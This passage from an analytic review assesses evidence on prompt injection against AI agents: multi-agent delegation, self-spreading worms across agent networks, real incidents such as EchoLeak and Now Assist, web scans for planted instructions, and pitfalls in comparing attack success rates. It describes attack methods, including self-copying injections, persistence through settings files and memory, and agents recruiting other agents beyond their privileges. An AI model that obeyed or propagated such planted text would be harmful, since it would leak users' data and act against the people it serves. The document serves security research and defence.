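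The trust setting also controlled how strictly the agent checked requests and how much detail it added, so some of this rise was built into the experiment. The conversations cover 19 scenarios, three trust levels and six model-framework pairs, which leaves four or five conversations for each combination of the three. The results are decent evidence that cooperative agents overshare when developers tell them to trust each other, but don't show how often an attacker could exploit this.

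### Whether delegation raises or lowers the risk

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison of one agent with several in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They gave the same harmful tasks to a single agent and to 12 multi-agent designs, in a web browser, on a desktop and in a coding environment. With GPT-4o, the multi-agent designs completed more of the harmful tasks than the single agent in 27 of 36 comparisons, fewer in 7 and the same number in 2.

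In the browser, the single agent completed 10% of the harmful tasks. An orchestrator with one general-purpose sub-agent completed 5%, but an orchestrator with two specialised sub-agents completed 38%. The specialists received small steps, such as clicking a button or filling in a field, that looked harmless on their own. Four agents that shared the work without an orchestrator, and could each see the whole task, completed 7%. In the coding tests, the design that passed work down a chain from designer to tester completed the most harmful tasks, 42.5%, compared with 9.4% for the single agent.

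The design made much less difference to newer models. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the coding tasks under any design, although simple delegation made even strong models more vulnerable on the desktop. Hagag and colleagues tested only malicious users, whereas an outsider who plants text in a web page must first get it past the agent that reads it.

Delegation can also defend against planted text. In *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the main agent starts a temporary worker for each tool call and declares in advance which fields it needs, such as a date or an amount. The worker reads the raw output and returns only those fields, so the main agent never sees the rest. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, this isolation alone cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 30.7% to 2.2%, but benign utility also fell from 63.5% to 56.1%. With extra checks on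 the workers' actions and a step that removes suspicious text, the ASR was 0.8% and benign utility was 64.4%.

These results are consistent if the risk depends on what passes between the agents rather than on how many there are. In the job-applicant system, free text from the database became part of another agent's instructions. In *AgentSys*, most such text never left the worker. The protection would be weaker when a task requires the main agent to read a long passage, because a field long enough for the passage can also hold an instruction.

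The *AgentSys* figures come from a fixed attack on a 2024 model, and Naik and colleagues' comparison used models from 2025 or earlier. To measure the effect of delegation in current models, an experimenter would need to give the same tools to a single agent and to several agents, and let the attacker adapt to each setup.

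## Experiments on injections that spread from agent to agent

In the delegation experiments, planted text only had to reach the agent that could do the harm. Researchers have also tested text that includes an instruction for each agent to pass it on, so that one poisoned email or file could reach agents the attacker has never contacted. They call an agent infected once it has taken up the text, though the exact test varies. In some simulations nearly every agent ended up infected, while in others the infection died out within three rounds.

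### What spreading requires

Each transfer from one agent to the next is a hop. A hop needs delivery and compliance, like any injection, but the agent must also pass the text on in a form that the next agent will obey. The success rate per hop is therefore

q = P(delivered) × P(obeyed given delivered) × P(passed on intact given obeyed)

Suppose many firms run mailbox assistants like the one described earlier, and q is 50%. If each assistant writes only to the next one in a chain, the probability that the text reaches the fifth is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If each infected assistant instead writes to five clean ones, it infects 2.5 of them on average, and the fifth round alone adds an average of about 98 infections. The chance that the text dies out early is about 4%.

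Spread in the second network depends on the average number of new infections that each infected agent causes, R = k × q, where k is the number of clean agents it contacts and q is the chance of infecting each one. The infection can sustain itself only if R is above 1. With five contacts, q needs to be only a little above 20%. At that rate, fewer than one chain in a hundred would get past the third hop.

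This arithmetic assumes that hops are independent. But copies of one model tend to all obey or all refuse the same text, so an injection in a network of identical agents may be more likely to spread to nearly all of them or to almost none.

### Chains, towns and mailboxes in 2024

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested chains of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read a poisoned email, PDF or web page, and later agents, such as a summariser and an editor, worked on its output. Attacks involving scams, false content or malicious links counted as successful only if the last agent produced the harmful output without revealing the planted text. The success rate was about 20% lower when agents saw only part of the conversation than when they saw all of it, because the chain broke if any agent failed to copy the planted text. Planted text with no instruction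 to copy it rarely got past the second agent.

A model also needs some skill to copy an injection. GPT-3.5 resisted infection better than GPT-4o because it more often garbled the self-copying text or did nothing useful with it, not because it ignored the text more often. Among failed attacks, GPT-4o had ignored the text in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%.

The same researchers simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. It took an average of 4.7 turns for every agent to be infected in the smallest town and about 10.7 in the largest. The time only roughly doubled while the population grew fivefold, as one would expect when each newly infected agent can infect others.

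But the infection spread only if the planted text also manipulated the agents' memory. Each agent retrieved three memories at a time, partly according to how important the model had rated them. GPT-4o gave the planted text an average of 1.9 out of 10, so agents retrieved other memories instead and the infection ended after three turns. When the text included a request for a high rating, GPT-4o gave it 10 every time.

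Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, studied email assistants that search old mail for context when they write a new message. If the search retrieves a poisoned email, the model may copy it into the outgoing message along with private data. They built mailboxes of 100 emails for each of 20 employees from the public Enron archive and added the poisoned email. They then multiplied the rates for retrieval, exact copying and leaking at least one private item. When the software fetched 20 emails for context, the combined rate was around 20% for both replies and expanded drafts. They conclude that the worm would reach a new assistant about once in every five emails.

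That figure depends heavily on the size of the mailbox. If the software fetched 20 emails out of about 100 at random, it would include the poisoned one a fifth of the time. In a separate test, the software fetched 70% of the mailbox, and the best of five opening paragraphs got the email retrieved 77% of the time, barely better than the 70% expected by chance. In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, the software might retrieve the same worm far less often unless its text closely resembled what the user was writing about.

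Once retrieved, the text survived copying well. In a simulated chain of 20 employees with retrieval guaranteed, Gemini 1.5 Flash copied it and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop, and 40% to 80% of the time by the twentieth. The rate stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Exact copying makes a worm easy to detect. A detector that compared the model's input with its output caught every worm in the researchers' tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary cases.

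The later conference version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reports that each assistant compromises 20 others within one to three days. The researchers tested the worm only in the laboratory, on an application they had written. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that "zero-click", the usual description of this worm, means only that the recipient doesn't have to open a link or attachment. The assistant still has to store, retrieve and process the email automatically.

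### Agent Smith's equation

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) spread an image instead of text. Their agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that accepts images, and each kept an album of the last ten images it had seen. In every round, the software paired the agents at random, one to ask a question and one to answer. The questioner picked an image from its album, and the answerer added that image to its own album. The researchers altered one image so that questioners would always pick it and both agents would produce a chosen harmful sentence.

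They describe the spread with this equation:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here c is the share of agents that carry the image after t rounds. The product c(1 − c) is the chance that a pair has a questioner with the image and an answerer without it, and β is the chance that the image then passes to the answerer. This term is divided by two because there are half as many pairs as agents. The last term represents recovery, where γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round because newer images have pushed it out of the album. A carrier shows the harmful behaviour with probability α, so the infected share is αc.

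The share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β if β is greater than 2γ, and falls to zero otherwise. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, 75% of agents eventually carry the image, while with γ = 0.4 the infection dies out. The time to reach a given share grows only with the logarithm of the population. With perfect transmission and no recovery, a billion agents would take about 14 more rounds than a million.

In simulations of 256 agents that started with the image in one album, 81% to 91% of agents were producing the exact harmful sentence by round 16, and about 98% or more by round 24. In the best-known run, with a million agents, nearly all were infected before round 32. The researchers started that run with the image in 1,024 albums to save computing time. Starting with one album would have added about 14 rounds, according to their equation.

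Recovery affected the spread, as the equation predicts. In one setting, cutting the album from ten images to two reduced the infected share at round 16 from 78% to 54%. When the researchers altered the image less, in some cases it kept spreading but the agents stopped producing the exact sentence, so α fell while β stayed high. A plain text injection, tried for comparison, infected no agents.

Mixing models gave no protection in this experiment. When half the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5 and half on another open model, InstructBLIP, almost all agents of both kinds became infected. But the attackers had designed the image to work against both models, which would be hard for an outsider to do with models whose internals are secret. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026), a study of defences, also uses LLaVA-1.5 for all 128 agents in its main experiments, and acknowledges that a shared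 model makes the attack easier to spread. Its results therefore can't show how fast such an image would spread among current commercial agents.

### Worms in current agent software

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an unmodified version of the agent software OpenClaw. They planted text with instructions for the agent to copy it into a settings file that the software loads at every start. A trial succeeded only if the text reached that file, a harmful command ran after a restart, and the agent then passed the text on during a routine exchange. An infected agent had up to three attempts to infect its target, each with up to eight turns of conversation.

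Over 2,250 trials, the success rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. After only one attempt it was 22% for Kimi and 62% for MiniMax, so persistence accounts for part of these figures. The researchers also ran 30 chains for each of three routes, stopping after five hops:

| How the text travels | Success per trial, all five models | Success per hop in chains | Mean chain length |
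|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 86% | 4.1 |
| Recommended skill | 82% | 96% | 4.8 |
| Agents copy it out | 55% | 74% | 3.0 |

The per-hop rates appear to come from MiniMax-M2.5 alone, the most compliant of the five models. Its chains were shortest when the agents had to write the text out themselves. With each copy, the wording became vaguer and less authoritative, until an order from a coordinator had become a suggestion from a peer. Text spread through a web page or a skill doesn't degrade this way because every victim fetches the same original.

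*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies the same problem among personal assistants that have private memories and can't message each other. They are connected only by the files their users exchange. An assistant reads a poisoned report, stores the injected instruction in memory, and later puts it into a new document that someone else's assistant reads. Because the instruction degraded when assistants copied it from memory, the main attack has the assistants send each new document to the attacker's server, which inserts a fresh copy. In the larger simulations, this attack infected 60% to 80% of assistants on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the longest chains reached eight hops.

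These results are more worrying than those from 2024 because the model is recent and the users only asked for ordinary reading and writing. But the researchers had tuned the attack to each model beforehand, and it works only if the assistant is allowed to send documents to unknown servers. If that traffic were blocked, the attack would have to rely on copying from memory again. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which attacks through coding agents' skill files and social posts never made a second hop.

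Measurements of harm can miss a spreading infection. When Zhang and colleagues limited OpenClaw to a short list of safe commands, the attack success rate fell to 0% because the harmful command never ran. But the injected text still reached the settings file in 75% of trials and was passed on in 70%, almost as often as before. Agents in the weaker *Agent Smith* runs also carried the infection without causing harm. Running OpenClaw's tools in a sandbox, a sealed environment that discards changes to files afterwards, stopped both the harm and the spread.

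### Ideas that spread through a team

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would adopt a belief and persuade others of it. Six coding agents shared a project, and the researchers used a system prompt to make one of them a committed advocate of the belief. That agent's only tool was direct messages. A language model then scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3, and only a score of 3 counted as infection. This setup skips the first step of a real attack, in which an outsider would have to convert the first agent by injection.

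Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 never adopted the idea that AI systems should dominate humans, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model sometimes did. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely. DeepSeek V3.2 scored low on one of the harmless ideas mainly because it didn't write to its memory file, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model resisted the idea.

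How the agents were connected made a large difference. Few agents adopted the idea when the first agent could message only one other, which could then reach the rest. The messages had evolved in teams where every agent could message every other, so messages evolved in this more restricted network might have spread to more agents.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas made the agents almost immune. Written warnings worked less well against *AgentWorm*, and even the most specific one lowered the success rate from 65% to just 37%. The models and attacks both differed, so it's unclear whether beliefs are easier to warn against than instructions disguised as routine setup. Papadopoulos and colleagues call mind viruses a "real but currently limited risk".

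### Network shape and shared memory

Other studies vary the network's shape more systematically, but they measure different outcomes. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) tested trees, chains, stars, rings and meshes, and counted a success only when outside content caused the intended effect at the far end of the network. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked a meaningless codeword through networks of five agents. An agent can repeat a codeword without obeying any instruction, so the resulting rates measure how text spreads rather than how often agents are hijacked. The study also appears to pair each of six agent frameworks with a single shape, so it is hard to tell whether the framework or the shape caused a difference.

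*Corrupting Ties* (2026) plants biases in one or more agents and tracks the other agents' decisions. It also measures how much two runs without any injection differ, because agents' answers vary from run to run and this variation could otherwise be mistaken for contagion. Most other experiments of this kind lack this control.

Apparent contagion may also involve no transmission between agents. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, a single call to GPT-4o-mini chose actions for two robots. Text planted in the first robot's observations led the second, whose own observations were clean, to break objects in up to 100% of runs, but that text was in the model's input when it chose the second robot's action. When each robot had its own call, the rate at which the second robot broke objects fell from three runs in five to none in five. Text planted in the second robot's observations never affected the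 first robot, whose action the model wrote before the second's.

The same study includes one real test of transmission, through a memory that the robots shared. The researchers wrote a version of the text that presented the harmful action as a way to protect the food the second robot was moving. This text entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in the second robot's reasoning in four. It led to a harmful action in only one run, after the second robot had finished its own task.

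### From identical agents to mixed networks

No experiment has followed a worm through thousands of agents with different models, owners and settings. The large numbers in *AgentWorm* come from a projection that uses the infection rates from its trials and assumes 40,000 agents that each meet five others per cycle. If owners clean up 5% of infections per cycle, the projection predicts 95% to 97% of agents will end up infected. If each agent meets only one other per cycle and owners clean up half of infections, it predicts the infection will die out. The result therefore depends as much on the assumed contact and cleanup rates as on the measured infection rates.

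The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the effect of mixing models. If agents meet at random, the infection stops growing once the share of immune agents exceeds 1 − 1/R. With five contacts, MiniMax's 84% gives an R of 4.2, so about 76% of agents would have to be immune. Kimi's 40% gives an R of 2, so half would be enough. In a chain, one immune agent is enough to stop the infection. A firm could therefore gain more from putting one resistant model at a bottleneck than from scattering several through a well-connected network.

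Two of the findings should carry over to networks that mix models, because neither depends on every agent running the same one. Injected text becomes less effective when agents rewrite it at every hop, whether it travels in messages or in shared files. An infection that can't persist in a memory, mailbox or settings file also has little time to spread. The evidence on rewriting, however, comes from two teams that both used OpenClaw.

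The speeds and final shares are much less likely to carry over to real agents, which don't meet a new random partner every round. Zhang and colleagues also note that ordinary messages would dilute the planted text and that people might notice a strange request to change an agent's settings. But the immunity of Claude and GPT models in *Mind Viruses* may not last. It held against a few evolved messages, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a later OpenAI model than the one in that study, spread an attack tuned to it through most of a simulated network.

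## Evidence from deployed systems

All the rates so far come from tests that researchers or developers arranged. They don't show how often attackers hijack the agents that people actually use. There is some field evidence on this, but most of it lacks a usable denominator:

| Evidence | What it can show | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations on real products | An attack can work outside the laboratory | None, because researchers publish the flaws they find and seldom the products that resisted |
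| Confirmed attacks | Somebody was harmed | None, because nobody knows how many attacks failed or went unnoticed |
| Scans for planted instructions | Somebody tried | The pages or messages searched, if the organisation publishes the number |
| Product surveys | Which products have risky features | The products that the surveyors chose |

Confirmed attacks are the scarcest kind of evidence. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Proofpoint wrote in *Notes from Underground* that most reports of prompt injection still came from research and speculation, and that they had not yet seen attackers use hidden text regularly or on a large scale. Proofpoint sees only part of the world's traffic, so this doesn't rule out victims.

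### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a user's emails, files and chats to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built an attack on it that required an outsider only to send an email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering an employee's question, it could include confidential data in its answer in a form that made the employee's software send the data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

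Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the flaw to several failures in a row. Copilot put the outsider's email in the same input as the company's internal documents. A classifier missed the injection, a filter missed the outgoing link in Copilot's answer, and the rules on which sites the software could contact had a gap. Closing that gap would have stopped the automatic theft even if the model had followed the email's instructions. A test that measured only whether the model followed injected instructions would therefore have missed much of what made this product vulnerable.

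Many companies could have been exposed. Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, and Aim Security's *EchoLeak* states that the default settings had very likely put readers' organisations at risk. The repair took five months. According to The Decoder, Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May. Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers before Aim Security published the flaw in June, so customers had nothing to install.

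*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both scores measure how bad an attack could be, not how often one would succeed.

Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that no customers were affected. The company was well placed to check because the data passed through its systems. Victims could hardly have contradicted the claim, because, as Reddy and Gujral point out, an employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

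ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, would have been even harder for a victim to notice. *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains that the attack sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. This evidence, too, comes from a demonstration rather than an attack on the public.

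### Agents that recruit each other in Now Assist

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work, and Now Assist is its set of AI agents. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that one of these agents could be tricked into recruiting another to do an attacker's work (The Hacker News, November 2025).

Costello tested attacks on ServiceNow's agents, always with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection turned on. In one test, Costello created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read other people's, and had this user put an instruction in a ticket. An agent working for an administrator then read the ticket. This agent's job was only to categorise tickets, but it found a second agent that could read and change records, and the second agent copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's. In other tests, the agents gave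 the attacker an administrator's role and sent data out by email.

Dividing the tools between two agents should have limited the damage, but Now Assist's default settings removed this protection and allowed boundary laundering. Agents deployed in the same place joined one team and could find each other automatically. They also acted with the privileges of the administrator who had started the task, although the instruction came from someone with almost no privileges.

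The attacker needed an account that could create tickets, and Costello says that such attacks work only if the agents' tools run without human approval. SecurityBrief UK reports that ServiceNow has 8,400 business customers, but that figure counts everyone who uses the platform, so it is a poor estimate of how many had exposed agents.

AppOmni says ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. Costello describes only tests and mentions no victims. AppOmni had a commercial interest in the finding, since it announced a product to block such attacks in the same month (AppOmni, 2025). Still, if ServiceNow did call the behaviour intended, the dispute is over whether it counts as a flaw, not whether it happens. An estimate of the problem based on counting software patches would include EchoLeak but miss Now Assist.

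### Long lists of broken products

Researchers have found flaws like these in many products. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how, in August 2025, Johann Rehberger published one report a day on such flaws. By the middle of the month the reports covered ten tools, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Devin. The reports are strong evidence that the problem was widespread among the leading products of the time. But Rehberger set out to publish flaws, so his reports can't be used to estimate what share of products were vulnerable or how often an attack on any of them would succeed.

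Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in demonstrations over about ten days in July 2026, using methods that ranged from a browser attack to poisoned memory. In the browser case, Manifold Security found that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome did not check whether clicks were real. Any other extension the user had installed could therefore fake a click and start one of nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail.

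That flaw is serious, but unlike the attacks measured in earlier sections, exploiting it doesn't require planting an instruction in anything Claude reads. A model that resisted every injection would be just as exposed, so including such cases in a count of prompt injections makes the count harder to interpret.

### Searching the web for planted instructions

A scan can report how many web addresses were searched as well as how many injections were found. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The addresses were from October 2025 and came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Of 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 as instructions to AI systems. Most of the others were harmless text such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

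The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million, across 285 of 24.8 million hosts. The researchers found about 3,300 more by searching directly for injections on two search engines for internet-connected machines. Because of that targeted search, these extra finds help describe what people plant but not how common it is.

These are the purposes of all 15,387 injections, some of which had more than one:

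| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make it reveal that it is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but many of the disruptive texts look more like site owners retaliating against scrapers. The most common template is a request for random numbers. Only 157 injections contained destructive commands, and 13 were meant to steal data. Site operators planted 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own pages, and 2% were in comments or other posts by users. Most benchmarks simulate an attack in which a stranger plants text somewhere the user trusts. Such attacks were therefore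 a small part of what the scan found.

Many of the instructions would also not reach a model that receives only a page's text. More than half of those from site operators were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with the page.

To measure compliance, the researchers asked 13 models, none of which had tools to misuse, to summarize 100 of the injected pages. Each page came in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. Closed commercial models obeyed the injection in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%) and small open models in 50 of 1,200 (4.2%). The small models obeyed most often with plain text (8%), probably because this format removes the signs that the instruction was hidden. The rate for complete server responses was 0.2%, but this overstates the models' resistance because about a quarter of those runs failed with an error, often because the input was too long.

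Google also searched Common Crawl for injections, first by matching known phrases, then with its Gemini model and finally with human reviewers. Its researchers found helpful notes for AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses or keep agents away, and pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. A small number of injections were designed to steal data, and the example the researchers published was a website author's experiment. Others were meant to make an agent delete the user's files, but Google thought these unlikely to work. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint also found a mixture of harmless and malicious text.

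Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying counts, we can't tell whether this means a few dozen more pages or many thousands. The rise could also come from a few new sites that repeat one text on every page.

Both scans probably make attackers look cruder than they are. A search for stock phrases, such as commands to ignore the model's instructions, misses injections that read like an ordinary request from the user. Sites can also show an injection to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else. A crawl of public pages leaves out emails and private documents, and it reveals little about networks where agents read each other's posts, such as Moltbook.

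### Attempts recorded as successes

Some of the planted text is clearly criminal. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam advertisement with 24 hidden injections meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Its researchers know of no confirmed case of this working on a real ad-checking system. They grade attacks by the attacker's intent, so a "critical" injection is one that would do great damage if a model obeyed it. Khodayari and colleagues note that neither Unit 42 nor Google estimates how common injections are on the public web.

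Zscaler, another security company, described two campaigns in 2026. One used fake software documentation to get agents to make a payment, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency platform. Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 models. Four models failed on the payment scam and two misjudged the imitation site. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", but the failures it measured were in its own tests.

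A public database of AI incidents then listed the campaigns. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a summary labelled as AI-generated, states that they resulted in financial losses. Zscaler's main findings describe attempts to trick agents but report no such losses. A researcher counting entries in the database could easily record a confirmed theft when the original evidence shows only hidden prompts on live web pages and some agents that failed in laboratory tests.

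### The claim that 11% of agents survive

Nobody gave a hostile document to the 100 production agents described in Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), which reported in June that only 11% of them "survive a single hostile document". The article drew on Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), which had a more careful headline, but both headlines suggest that the agents passed or failed a test.

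The figure comes from *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* by Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), who scored each agent from public evidence, such as the vendor's documentation, published flaws and other people's research. Adversa AI's website for the project describes the method as "not a penetration test or hands-on security audit". An automated system of AI models collected the evidence and calculated the scores, and people reviewed the results it flagged. Adversa AI, which led the project, is an AI security company, although Help Net Security calls the researchers independent.

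Each agent received a score for its attack surface, from 1 to 10, and one for its defences, from 0 to 15. The 11% are those with an attack surface of at least 5 and defences of at least 7:

| | Defences below 7 | Defences of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface of 5 or more | 40% | 11% |
| Attack surface below 5 | 16% | 33% |

Overall, 44% of the agents met the standard for defences. Three quarters of those fell outside the 11% because they offered attackers fewer ways in, which is an advantage, not a failure.

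The combined score is also easy to misread. Adversa AI calculates it as

score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

where A is the attack surface, D the defences and B the damage that a hijacked agent could do. When D is 7, the score equals B. An agent with a B of 8 then falls in the band for minimal risk, while one with the same defences and a B of 3 counts as high risk, although it could do much less harm. The formula rewards powerful agents with good defences. That may be useful to a buyer who wants such an agent, but it doesn't measure resistance to attack.

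Missing information also lowers the scores. A company can get at most one of three points for a defence it doesn't document, and optional protections don't count. Neelou and colleagues found public evidence for only 17% of the defence points they awarded, so some agents may be better protected than their scores suggest.

Neelou and colleagues conclude that one hostile document could compromise almost any of the agents, because nearly all of them could read private data, read text from strangers and send information out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". These abilities make data theft possible, but it happens only if the model obeys the document and the other safeguards fail, and the survey tested neither. The 11% have large attack surfaces by definition, so there is no reason to think that only they would survive such an attack.

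### Why high laboratory rates and few known losses can both be true

The number of losses that the public hears about depends on much more than how often models obey:

known losses = attacks sent × P(delivered) × P(obeyed) × P(harm not blocked) × P(noticed and reported)

Each probability assumes that the steps before it have happened. Most of the experiments in earlier sections measure the third factor, sometimes together with the second. As an invented example, suppose attackers send 100,000 injections, agents read 10% of them and obey 5% of those, and other safeguards stop 80% of the resulting actions. That leaves 100 losses. If victims notice and report 10% of them, the public learns of 10. A 5% success rate in the laboratory could therefore coexist with one publicly known loss per 10,000 attacks.

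Exposure on the open web seems to be low. If an agent read pages at random and followed injections 0.6% of the time, as the closed models did in the summary test, it would follow about one injection per 20 million pages, and most of those injections would only spoil a summary. Real agents don't choose pages at random, though. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections on the most popular sites and more on job listings and shopping sites, so the risk depends on the task. An attacker can also email a particular company's assistant directly, without waiting for it to find a page.

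Attackers also need a reason to target agents. Contestants in Gray Swan's competitions could win prize money for hijacking an agent, but criminals can still make money by deceiving people directly, which Proofpoint suggests is the main reason they haven't switched to hijacking agents. Google's researchers add that, in the past, hijacked systems often couldn't carry out a harmful task reliably. Both expect this to change as agents become more capable. Proofpoint also found tools for sale, from about $150 a month, that produce injections in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Some of these tools may not work. In one PDF, the instruction was in a place where an agent might never read it.

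Laboratory attackers usually have an easier job as well. An outsider attacking a product has to get past every safeguard, often without learning which one stopped the attempt. EchoLeak shows that a skilled team can do this. It also shows that a flaw can be fixed before it causes any known harm, because the people who found it told Microsoft and published only after the repair.

The last factor is the hardest to estimate. A victim of EchoLeak or ShadowLeak might have seen nothing unusual. In the Now Assist case, the agents used the administrator's own privileges, so the theft could have looked like authorised work. Neelou and colleagues judged that 38% of the agents in their survey can complete irreversible actions before any monitoring would plausibly react. Companies that discover an attack may also prefer not to disclose it.

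News coverage, by contrast, can make agent hijacking look more common than it is. Alongside the 11% figure, Tech Times describes an AI agent that broke into more than 600 firewalls. The attacker used that agent to carry out the break-ins, so the case is an attack made with AI, not an example of an agent hijacked by planted text.

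## When attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate, and what it estimates depends on the threat model, the criterion for success and the rule for counting attempts. Two ASRs can be compared if the quantities they estimate mean the same thing and each test measures its own quantity accurately. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) find that studies of AI security often make invalid comparisons, similar to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

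Their examples are all jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. The arguments about counting and judging apply to agents unchanged, but others need adapting. A jailbreak always reaches the model, whereas an agent may never read the planted text. An agent also has a legitimate task to do, so its ASR should be reported with a measure of benign utility. A program can often check whether an agent sent an email, which is easier than deciding whether a paragraph is harmful.

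### One response against 392

In a 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreaking method against Llama 2 13B and 0.31 for GCG, an older method that adds a computed string of characters to the request. Huang's method leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one method got far more attempts than the other. Huang's team tried 49 settings and drew eight responses from each, then used the most promising of the 392. GCG got one response per request. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, 392 independent responses will include at least one harmful one 98% of the time. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 therefore doesn't show which method is better. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using the strings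 it generated along the way.

To measure the effect of repetition alone, they also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with more random sampling, and 83% of the requests produced at least one response that the judge counted as a success. The requests came from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods, which had reported success rates of 31% for unmodified requests, with one response each, and 88% for the best method, with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but repetition could account for most of the best method's apparent advantage.

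Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared a method that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in science fiction. Against the model Vicuna, the rewriting method's success rate was 32 percentage points higher when it could draw up to 25 responses and the fiction method only one. When both could draw five, it was 50 points lower. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting method could run, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

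The same problem arises with agents. *AgentXploit* (2026) reports an ASR of 41.5% for handwritten attacks on GPT-4.1 in AgentDojo and 79.2% for an automated attacker that could revise its text up to 50 times. Part of that gap comes from better text and part from extra attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, reports both how often the first attempt succeeds and how often any attempt does over the same 1,024 cases, which makes such gaps easier to interpret.

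### Why an average doesn't give the rate after many attempts

When success rates differ between scenarios, the formula for repeated attempts overstates the attacker's success, sometimes by a lot. Suppose 0.5% of attempts succeed on average. If every scenario has that rate, 100 independent attempts will succeed at least once in 39% of scenarios. If one scenario in twenty has a rate of 10% and the others have zero, the average is still 0.5%, but 100 attempts will succeed at least once in only 5% of scenarios.

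With k independent attempts in every scenario and an average rate of p̄ per attempt, the average share of scenarios with at least one success must lie within these limits:

p̄ ≤ share of scenarios ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k

The upper limit applies when all scenarios are equally vulnerable, and the lower limit applies when the attack always works in some scenarios and never in the rest. For an average success rate of 0.5% and 100 attempts, the range is 0.5% to 39%, which is too wide to be of much use.

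Gray Swan's 2026 competition shows how far off the formula can be. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, an average of about 320 for each of the 37 scenarios, and 0.5% succeeded. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable and received the same number of attempts, the formula would predict at least one success in about 30 of them. Dziemian and colleagues report successes in 13. Uneven vulnerability probably explains much of the difference, although attempts weren't spread evenly and participants learned as they went.

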